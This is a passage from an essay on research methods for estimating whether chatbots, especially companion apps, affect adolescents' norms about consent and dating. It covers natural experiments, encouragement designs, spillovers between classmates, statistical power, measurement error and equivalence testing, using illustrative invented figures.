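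Suppose they had asked both groups how acceptable it is to keep asking someone out after a refusal, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Early October 2025 | Late March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-old users | 34 | 30 | −4 |
| 18-year-old users | 32 | 31 | −1 |
| **Difference-in-differences** | | | **−3** |

If the 17-year-olds' average would otherwise have fallen by one point as well, losing the chats lowered their acceptance of persistence by three points. The first survey has to come before the announcement because the two-hour limit had already changed how minors used the app by the time the chats closed.

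With an age limit, the best comparison is between people just under and just over 18, but those under 18 were shut out only briefly. Among users who were within six months of their 18th birthday when the chats closed, the average wait was three months, and by late March two-thirds would have been old enough to return. A study of 15-year-olds would cover a much longer interruption, but 15- and 18-year-olds differ in so many ways that their beliefs could easily follow different trends. Regaining access also coincides with other changes, because many people leave school and home at about 18 and meet new classmates with different norms.

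The comparison would also measure the effect of stopping, which isn't just the reverse of the effect of starting. If two years of role-play had permanently convinced a boy that persistence works, he would still believe it in March. The estimate might then be zero because the chatbot's influence had lasted.

Some 17-year-olds will have kept access by giving a false age, and some adults will have lost it because an age check misclassified them as minors. Suppose 70% of the 17-year-olds and 5% of the 18-year-olds lost access, a difference of 65 percentage points. If the restriction influenced beliefs only by removing the chats, a three-point difference in beliefs between the groups would mean an effect of 3 / 0.65, or about 4.6 points, on those who lost access because of it.

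Others will have moved to another app. If a girl went from Character.AI to a rival with similar characters, her exposure hardly changed. Researchers would then be measuring the effect of one company closing its chats, which is useful, but they would learn little about the influence of chatbots in general. The keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues ended too early to record such moves, but if the monitoring company kept recording, researchers could use its data to see where Character.AI's younger users went.

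An ordinary survey of 17-year-olds would also include few heavy users, so even a large effect on them would barely change the average. Researchers would have needed a list of regular users before the chats closed.

The study is almost impossible now because nobody seems to have measured these users' beliefs before the restriction. Asking them today what they thought in October 2025 would not help much, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The year-long panel of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues included only adults and covered their well-being and social lives. General surveys of teenagers sometimes include a question on consent, but they would help only if they also recorded who used Character.AI. No published study appears to have used the restriction to examine adolescents' norms.

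### What happens to the records

Chat histories could at least show what minors had read before the restriction, but access to them is now in doubt. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Forty-two attorneys general objected to any sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court must still approve it. According to the company's announcement of the result, the buyer will receive user data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

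That keeps strangers from buying children's most private conversations. It may also mean that the records disappear unless the bankrupt company or a court preserves them. It is less clear how this applies to the users who would matter most in the comparison. Everyone who was 17 when the chats closed had turned 18 by the auction, so an account that now belongs to an adult may contain conversations from childhood.

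Researchers shouldn't obtain these records without the users' agreement. They could ask former users, and the parents of those who are still minors, to request the users' chat histories and donate them, as the adults in Karnam and colleagues' ChatGPT study did with their own. Donation would preserve at least some evidence of what the characters taught about refusals.

### Bans and roll-outs elsewhere

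Action by Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round online blocks increased. The study measured adults' coding output, but teenagers who miss a favourite chatbot character also have a strong reason to get round a block. A researcher who recorded only the official dates of a ban would greatly overestimate how long people went without access.

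Countries are also giving pupils access to chatbots. Estonia's AI Leap programme, for example, began with students in grades 10 and 11 in the 2025–26 school year. When a whole age group starts in the same year, researchers have nobody of the same age in the country to compare them with. They might instead compare schools that use the tools a lot with schools that use them little, but the two kinds of school may differ in other ways, which is the problem Jaeger and colleagues found with MTV ratings.

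Jaeger and colleagues contrast their case with research on television in which exposure changed in different places at different times, including studies of Brazilian soap operas and Indian cable channels. A government could stagger exposure to chatbots deliberately. If it can't equip every school at once, it could draw lots to decide which schools start in September and which start a year later, and survey pupils in all of them about norms before either group starts. The second group would lose little by waiting, and comparing the two groups during that year would be a true experiment. But schools mostly adopt general-purpose chatbots, so the result would not apply to companion chatbots that pupils use at home.

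### Inviting people to start or stop

In an encouragement design, researchers randomly choose which teenagers to invite to start or stop using a chatbot, because they can't force anyone to do either. The invitation might be a free subscription for teenagers who don't yet use a chatbot, or a payment for regular users who stop for a term. Inviting minors to stop is easier to justify than inviting them to start, provided they have somewhere else to turn for support.

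Suppose 1,000 teenagers regularly use a companion chatbot, and researchers offer a random half of them money to give it up until the summer. In the group offered money, 40% stop, compared with 10% of the other group. At the end of term, the group offered money rates persisting after a refusal as 1.2 points less acceptable, on average, than the other group does.

The 1.2 points are the effect of the invitation, and they are a fair comparison because chance decided who received it. Comparing the people who stopped with the people who didn't would lose that advantage. To estimate the effect of stopping, researchers divide one difference by the other:

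effect of stopping = (difference in average belief) / (difference in the share who stopped)

In this example, the result is 1.2 / (0.40 − 0.10), or four points. Kearney and Levine used the same reasoning, with MTV's earlier ratings in place of a random invitation. Their critics objected that ratings, unlike random invitations, are correlated with many other characteristics of an area.

The division is valid only if the invitation changes beliefs solely by getting people to stop using chatbots. A letter warning teenagers about chatbots that flatter them and ignore refusals would break this rule, because it might make readers think about consent even if they kept using them. A plain offer of money is safer, but it could still suggest to a 14-year-old that adults consider her chatbot harmful, and lead her to read its replies more sceptically.

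The answer also applies only to the 30% who stopped because of the offer, not to those who would have stopped anyway or those who refused. The refusers probably include the most attached users, whom parents and regulators worry about most. Offering different people different amounts would help a little. If £100 persuades some heavy users whom £20 would not, researchers can see whether the effect on them differs.

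Influence between friends can also bias an encouragement design. If half of a friendship group is invited to stop using chatbots and does so, its members may spend more time talking to their uninvited friends and influence them. The two halves would then become more alike, and the difference between them would understate how much the whole group had changed.

### Varying how many classmates take part

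Researchers can measure this problem by randomising twice. They first randomly assign each school to have none, a few or most of its pupils in the programme, and then randomly choose which pupils take part. Aronow and Samii trace the method to work by the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran.

For adolescents' norms, the programme could be the more careful kind of chatbot suggested earlier for trials with teenagers. At the end of the year, everyone would answer an injunctive norm question: of every ten students in your year, how many think it is wrong to keep asking after a refusal? The average answers might look like this:

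| Share of the school given the careful chatbot | Pupils who had it | Pupils who did not |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 6.6 | 6.2 |

In the schools where 75% of pupils had the careful chatbot, those pupils scored 1.6 higher than pupils in schools where nobody had it. Their classmates without the chatbot also scored 1.2 higher than pupils in those schools, so most of the change came from sharing a school with so many others who had it. Researchers who ran a trial only in the 75% schools would see just the 0.4 difference between classmates and conclude that the chatbot hardly mattered.

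Between the two intermediate shares, giving the chatbot to three times as many pupils quadrupled the effect on the remaining classmates, from 0.3 to 1.2. A pattern like this would suggest that expectations shift faster once enough people share them. Researchers could not see this pattern by comparing only treated and untreated schools. Testing intermediate shares requires many more schools, since each share needs its own group.

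Some of the influence will pass between particular friends, which is harder to estimate. Suppose a quarter of pupils get the careful chatbot. The chance that at least one friend has it is 44% (1 − 0.75²) for a pupil with two friends and 94% for a pupil with ten. Pupils whose friends have the chatbot will therefore tend to have more friends than those whose friends don't, and popular pupils may already see the year group's norms differently. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each pupil by one divided by her chance of having, or not having, a friend with the chatbot, whichever applies to her. Among pupils with at least one such friend, a pupil with two friends would count as about 2.3 people (1 / 0.44), and one with ten friends as about 1.1.

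The correction can make a large difference. Aronow and Samii simulated a treatment that spread between friends, using real friendship networks from American schools. In the simulation, having a treated friend raised a student's number of after-school activities by about 0.5. A simple comparison of averages overstated this effect by 0.42, almost doubling it, while the weighted estimates showed no noticeable bias.

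These methods work best when pupils influence only others at their own school. Aronow and Samii's analysis treated each school as separate, which was reasonable for a programme based on meetings and wristbands at school. But a teenager's friends may also include cousins, teammates and people she knows only online, any of whom might send her a screenshot of what their chatbot said about jealous boyfriends. Choosing schools in different towns would reduce influence between schools. Researchers could also ask pupils how often they see other people's chatbot replies and where those people go to school, to gauge how much influence comes from outside.

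## Why small, slow and shared effects escape detection

A trial that randomises whole schools can measure influence between classmates, but it may need tens of thousands of pupils if the effect is small. If nearly everyone uses similar chatbots, or teenagers can't accurately report how they use them, the estimate may be wrong even with a huge sample.

### How many pupils a trial needs

The power of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and use a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no effect. A trial with two equal groups then needs about

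people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true effect is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, the study has an 80% chance of a significant result. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Pupils at the same school tend to answer alike, so a second pupil from one school adds less information than a pupil from another. If researchers randomise schools, they have to multiply the number of pupils by

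1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of pupils surveyed per school and *ρ*, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.02, the multiplier is about three.

| Effect size *d* | People per group if individuals are randomised | Pupils per group if schools are randomised | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|
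| 0.2 | 390 | 1,170 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 4,680 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 18,700 | 187 |

A *ρ* of 0.02 is realistic for some outcomes. *Efficacy evaluation of "Dat-e Adolescence"* reports values from 0.006 to 0.020 for earlier programmes against dating violence. In *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, Parker, Nunns and colleagues (2025) calculated 529 values from five British trials. Most of those based on pupils' own answers were below 0.04, but they reached 0.1 for experiences that pupils share, such as school climate.

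Perceived norms may well cluster by school, as school climate does, because when researchers ask how many pupils in the year check a partner's phone, everyone at a school is describing the same people. If *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier rises to almost 11, and detecting a *d* of 0.1 takes about 171 schools in each group. Surveying more pupils at each school would barely help, because at that *ρ*, 100 pupils from one school provide about as much information as nine independent pupils, and 300 provide less than ten would.

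*The Sources of Strength Australia Project*, the plan for a school programme trial, shows how large a trial researchers can usually run. It assumed a *ρ* of 0.04 and 300 pupils per school, and set a target of eight schools and 2,400 pupils per group to detect an effect of 0.33. Detecting an effect of 0.1 on the same assumptions would take about 87 schools per group.

Surveying participants before a trial as well as after it reduces the number of people the trial needs. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, a trial that randomises individuals needs a quarter fewer people, and at 0.7 it needs about half as many. But even the largest of the adult chatbot trials, with 2,028 participants, would have been big enough to detect only effects of about *d* = 0.12 or more in a simple comparison of two halves of its sample.

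Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. If the true effect is 0.05 and each group has 200 people, only results of about 0.2 or more, four times the true effect, would be significant. About one in 11 of those significant results would point in the wrong direction. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) gives a famous example. In two experiments with 30 people each, unscrambling words about old age supposedly made people walk more slowly, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.38. These results should have aroused suspicion, because the correlation between height and weight among American adults is only 0.44.

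### What poor measures hide

Random errors in a questionnaire weaken the correlations it can find, which statisticians call attenuation. The amount depends on reliability, here the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exposure measure × reliability of belief measure)

Suppose the true correlation between chatbot exposure and a belief about consent is 0.10. If the exposure measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the belief measure 0.7, researchers will see a correlation of about 0.05. They would need about 2,800 people to detect it with 80% power, instead of 780 with perfect measures.

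A reliability of 0.4 may be generous for teenagers' own reports of how much they use chatbots. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between self-reported and logged digital media use and found an average correlation of 0.38. If the logs were perfect, that would mean a reliability of only 0.38², or 0.14, and the study of consent would need nearly 7,800 people. Logs also contain errors, so the true reliability is probably somewhat higher, but only two of the comparisons came specifically from adolescents. Researchers can't apply a standard correction either, because the errors go in both directions. Of 49 comparisons of averages, people's estimates were too high in 23, too low in 23 and within 5% of the logs in three.

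People may find it even harder to report what kinds of conversations they have with chatbots than how much they use them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 adults how they used chatbots for personal questions and then analysed their chat histories. A language model sorted the messages into types, such as asking the chatbot to make a decision or asking it for help with planning one. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent type. Participants tended to overestimate how often they had asked for help with their own thinking and to underestimate how often they had asked the chatbot what to think or do. Some may have understood the categories differently from the language model, although 92% agreed afterwards that its report was accurate.

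These errors are biased in one direction, but the attenuation formula applies to random errors. If teenagers who give the socially approved answers about consent also describe their chatbot use more flatteringly, a survey could show a correlation where none exists.

Chat histories are a better record than memory, but a history from one company is incomplete. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 312 of 408 people who donated their ChatGPT data also used another AI service more than once a month. If a 14-year-old used ChatGPT for homework but discussed her boyfriend with Snapchat's chatbot, her ChatGPT history would not include the conversations about him.

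### When nearly everyone uses a chatbot

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most cases but would not explain why one person got cancer and another didn't. Similarly, if every teenager read much the same advice about jealousy from chatbots, researchers could not discover its influence by comparing teenagers.

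Comparing users with non-users gets harder well before every pupil uses chatbots. If half of pupils use them, a survey needs about 3,140 pupils to detect a *d* of 0.1 between the two groups. It needs about 3,400 if 64% use them, the share Pew found among American teenagers in 2025, and about 16,500 if 95% do. At 95%, the non-users would also be unusual, perhaps with very strict parents or no phone, so confounding would probably be worse too.

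Friends influence each other, which further shrinks the measured difference between chatbot users and non-users. If chatbots make users rate phone-checking five points more acceptable, and non-users' ratings rise four points through contact with users at school, a survey would show a difference of only one point. Detecting a one-point difference takes 25 times as many pupils as detecting a five-point difference.

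Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for much of the rise in teenage mental illness, makes a similar argument in his newsletter, After Babel. He says social media affected a whole cohort of young people, including those who don't use it, so correlations between individuals' use and their symptoms probably understate the harm. The logic is sound and explains why harm could go unnoticed. But it is not evidence of harm, because researchers would also see a weak correlation if a technology had no effect on anyone.

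Researchers can try comparing places instead. *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health* compares Norwegian municipalities using averages that include non-users. Average anxiety and social media use both rose between its two surveys, among both girls and boys. Such a comparison can test whether anxiety rose most where social media use rose most. It may work less well for chatbots, because the same few products became available almost everywhere within a couple of years.

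### Age, period and cohort

Another possibility is to look at whether teenagers' beliefs have changed since chatbots became common. But such trends mix age effects (people change as they grow up), period effects (events change everyone's views at the same time) and cohort effects (people born in different years differ from the start). Suppose surveys found these average ratings of how acceptable phone-checking is, from 0 to 100:

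| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14-year-olds | 40 | 36 |
| 18-year-olds | 44 | 40 |

One explanation is that teenagers become one point more tolerant of phone-checking each year as they get older, while something in society, possibly chatbots, makes everyone one point less tolerant each year. Another is that nobody's view changes between 14 and 18, but teenagers born in each new year are slightly less tolerant at 14 than those born the year before. Both explanations fit the teenagers born in 2008, who averaged 40 at both 14 and 18.

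More surveys of the same kind would not settle the matter, because the survey year always equals the birth year plus the person's age. If a model gives all three a straight-line trend, researchers can add any number to the slopes for age and birth year, subtract it from the slope for survey year, and get the same predictions. They can recognise a sudden break, such as a fall at every age in a single year, but a slow influence would produce a steady trend, which they can't attribute to age, birth year or survey year.

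Even a clear period effect would not show that chatbots caused it. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025, two weeks after Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors. An Australian researcher who found that 15-year-olds' views had changed by the following spring couldn't tell from the dates which event was responsible. Schools in England began following new guidance on relationships and sex education in September 2026. Political arguments about gender and consent also change from year to year, and reach teenagers partly through social media.

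Chatbot use also tends to grow as people get older. Among the adults in Cheng and colleagues' study, the number of messages each person sent roughly doubled every year. If teenagers' use grows in a similar way, a girl's exposure will increase just as she starts dating, when her views might have changed anyway.

### One set of data, many answers

Two teams can also reach different conclusions from the same survey by analysing it differently. The best-known dispute of this kind is about digital technology and adolescents' well-being. *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of the psychologist Amy Orben's thesis that she also published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019, used three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States.

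Orben listed the defensible ways to measure well-being, to measure technology use and to control for other factors. Each combination of these choices is a "specification". The British survey alone allowed 603,979,752 specifications, mostly because researchers can average its well-being questions in so many ways. She therefore ran about 20,000 of them. A specification curve shows the results from most negative to most positive, along with the choices behind each one.

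The table gives the median result for different groups of specifications in the British survey. A coefficient of −0.05 means that adolescents whose technology use was one standard deviation higher had well-being 0.05 standard deviations lower.

| Specifications | Median coefficient |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Without controls | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.005 |
| Adolescents rated their own well-being | −0.046 |
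| Parents or carers rated it | About 0 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |

The medians in the two American surveys were −0.035 and −0.005. In the British survey, wearing glasses was linked to lower well-being about one and a half times as strongly as technology use was. In one of the American surveys, eating potatoes had a link with well-being almost as strong as that of technology use. Orben concluded that the association was probably too small to justify a change in policy.

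Twenge, Haidt and colleagues disagreed in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). In 2022, critics reran the analysis on the same surveys, but separated social media from television and girls from boys. They gave each well-being scale equal weight, so that a scale with many parts could not dominate. They also left out controls that technology use might itself have changed, such as how close adolescents were to their parents, which Orben had included. Among girls, the critics' medians for social media ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, several times Orben's overall figures.

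The critics are right that a median is only as good as the list of specifications behind it. A median that combines girls' use of social media with boys' television viewing does not answer the question most parents ask. But both sides analysed correlations from single surveys, and a stronger correlation is not necessarily causal. Following the same people over time did not end the disagreement. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) did this in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* and found effects that were "small at best" and depended on the method of analysis. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) were still answering critics who accused them of hiding harm by combining data from different years, ages, countries and technologies.

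Researchers studying chatbots and norms have at least as many choices. Four measures of belief, six of exposure, three sets of controls and two age ranges would give them 144 specifications. If chatbots had no effect and nothing else linked use to beliefs, about seven of these would be significant at the 5% level on average. An overall measure of chatbot use would also group homework with romantic role-play, which is the same problem as combining television with social media.

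### Whether a small effect matters

A change that nobody would notice in a classroom could still matter to a health ministry. Suppose beliefs follow a bell curve and 5% of adolescents are beyond some cutoff, such as a worrying tolerance of persistence after a refusal. If everybody moves 0.1 standard deviations toward that cutoff, the share beyond it rises to about 6.1%, which is about 22,000 more people in a population of two million adolescents.

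*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 young Australians. Using social media for more than two hours a day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more adolescents per 100 having high depressive symptoms a year later (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9). The researchers call this increase small, but many parents might disagree.

However, the calculation for consent assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If chatbots mainly influence adolescents with moderate views, the average could rise by 0.1 standard deviations without anyone new passing the cutoff. If they mainly influence those close to the cutoff, the share past it could rise by much more than 1.1 percentage points.

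A small correlation in a survey is much weaker evidence than an equally small effect in a randomised trial. In large sets of questionnaire data, almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, as the results for glasses and potatoes suggest. A *d* of 0.1 between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, and a hidden factor that correlates at only 0.22 with both chatbot use and a belief would be enough to produce that correlation.

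Controlling for a confounder may not remove the confounding if researchers measure it badly. Suppose parental strictness correlates at 0.3 with both chatbot use and a belief, and chatbot use has no effect on the belief. Strictness alone would then create a correlation of 0.09 between them. If researchers control for strictness using a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.6, a correlation of about 0.04 will remain. In a survey as large as the Czech one (42,772 pupils), that correlation would be highly statistically significant. A larger sample reduces random error but not confounding, so it can make researchers more confident in a wrong answer. *Social media and youth mental health* (2024) uses simulations and specification curves to show how models that ignore confounders lead to biased conclusions.

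### Whether small effects add up

Funder and Ozer argue that a correlation of 0.05 can be very small for a single event and still have consequences in "the not-very long run". They cite the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated that a baseball player's skill correlates at only about 0.056 with whether he gets a hit on any one turn at bat. But over the roughly 550 turns in a season, skill separates stars from failures. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to an agreeable student who moves into a dormitory and has 20 social interactions a day, which would add up to 550 in less than a month.

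If luck on each turn at bat is independent, the correlation between a player's skill and his average over 550 turns is about 0.80. His skill stays the same all season, but his good and bad luck cancel out. For the girl who asks a chatbot about phones, each conversation would instead have to make a lasting change to her belief, and the baseball example can't show whether that happens.

Even the baseball figure of 0.80 would fall to 0.46 if the luck on any two turns correlated at just 0.01, for example because an injury affected many of them. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* argues that Abelson's assumptions are unlikely to hold in psychology and that a long-term effect can be smaller than the effect on a single occasion.

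In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues ask researchers who claim that a small effect matters to explain which processes would enlarge it and why others would not cancel it. An effect can grow through repetition or by spreading from one person to the next. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages about voting also influenced the friends of those who received them. An effect can also shrink as people get used to repeated messages, push back against them or return to their usual state. A 14-year-old might stop noticing her chatbot's stock advice about trust, or hear the opposite from her friends.

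Simple models show how much depends on these processes. In all four rows of the table, the girl has one relevant conversation a week for 40 weeks, and the first conversation moves her belief by 0.01 standard deviations.

| What happens to the shifts | After 10 weeks | After 40 weeks | 12 weeks after she stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them last | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% of the total fades each week | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
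| 50% of the total fades each week | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| All last, but each is 10% smaller than the one before | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

An experiment with a single conversation would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the initial shift of 0.01. A trial at the end of the school year would need about 100 people per group if every shift lasted, 1,600 if the total reached 0.10, and 39,000 if it reached only 0.02. The second case, in which the belief keeps fading, and the fourth, in which the girl has stopped listening, look identical for as long as the conversations continue. To tell them apart, researchers would have to question her again after she stops using the chatbot.

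If someone has one conversation a week and a fixed share of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total levels off at the effect of one conversation divided by that share. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment with rule-based and consequence-based chatbots, the differences between groups faded by about 23% and 14% a week. At those rates, the total would level off at between four and seven times the effect of one conversation. The participants were adults judging the same dilemmas again, and fading often slows with time, which would make the total larger. Still, if one ordinary conversation shifts a belief by 0.01, a ceiling of 0.04 to 0.07 is a more plausible guess than 0.40.

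### Showing that an effect is small

A nonsignificant result does not show that chatbots have no effect, because a small study would miss most effects. An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a stated size. Researchers first choose the smallest effect they would care about, for example a *d* of 0.1 in either direction. They then test separately whether the data rule out effects of 0.1 or more and effects of −0.1 or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the effect lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits gives the same result.

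| Result of an invented trial | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.02, 500 people per group | −0.08 to 0.12 | Unclear |
| *d* = 0.02, 2,000 people per group | −0.03 to 0.07 | Smaller than 0.1 |
| *d* = 0.05, 20,000 people per group | 0.03 to 0.07 | Real, but smaller than 0.1 |

If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 17.1/limit² people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. For a limit of 0.1, that is about 1,710 people per group, or 5,100 if researchers randomise schools and the multiplier is three. The trial of warm and cold chatbots by Kirk and colleagues would pass at this limit for emotional health, because even its 95% confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.05, falls within it.

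Researchers should set the limit before they see the data and base it on the consequences of an effect that size. With a limit of 0.1, up to about 11 more adolescents per 1,000 beyond a 5% cutoff would count as acceptable, and a ministry that considers this too many should choose a smaller limit. The limit should also be stricter when the measure is unreliable. If a belief scale has a reliability of 0.7, a true effect of 0.1 will appear as about 0.084, so researchers who use 0.1 as the limit could wrongly dismiss an effect that matters. Using 0.084 instead raises the number of participants needed to about 2,450 per group.

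An equivalence test also shows only whether the groups that researchers compare are similar. If friends had spread the chatbots' influence through both halves of a year group, the halves could easily pass the test even though both had changed.
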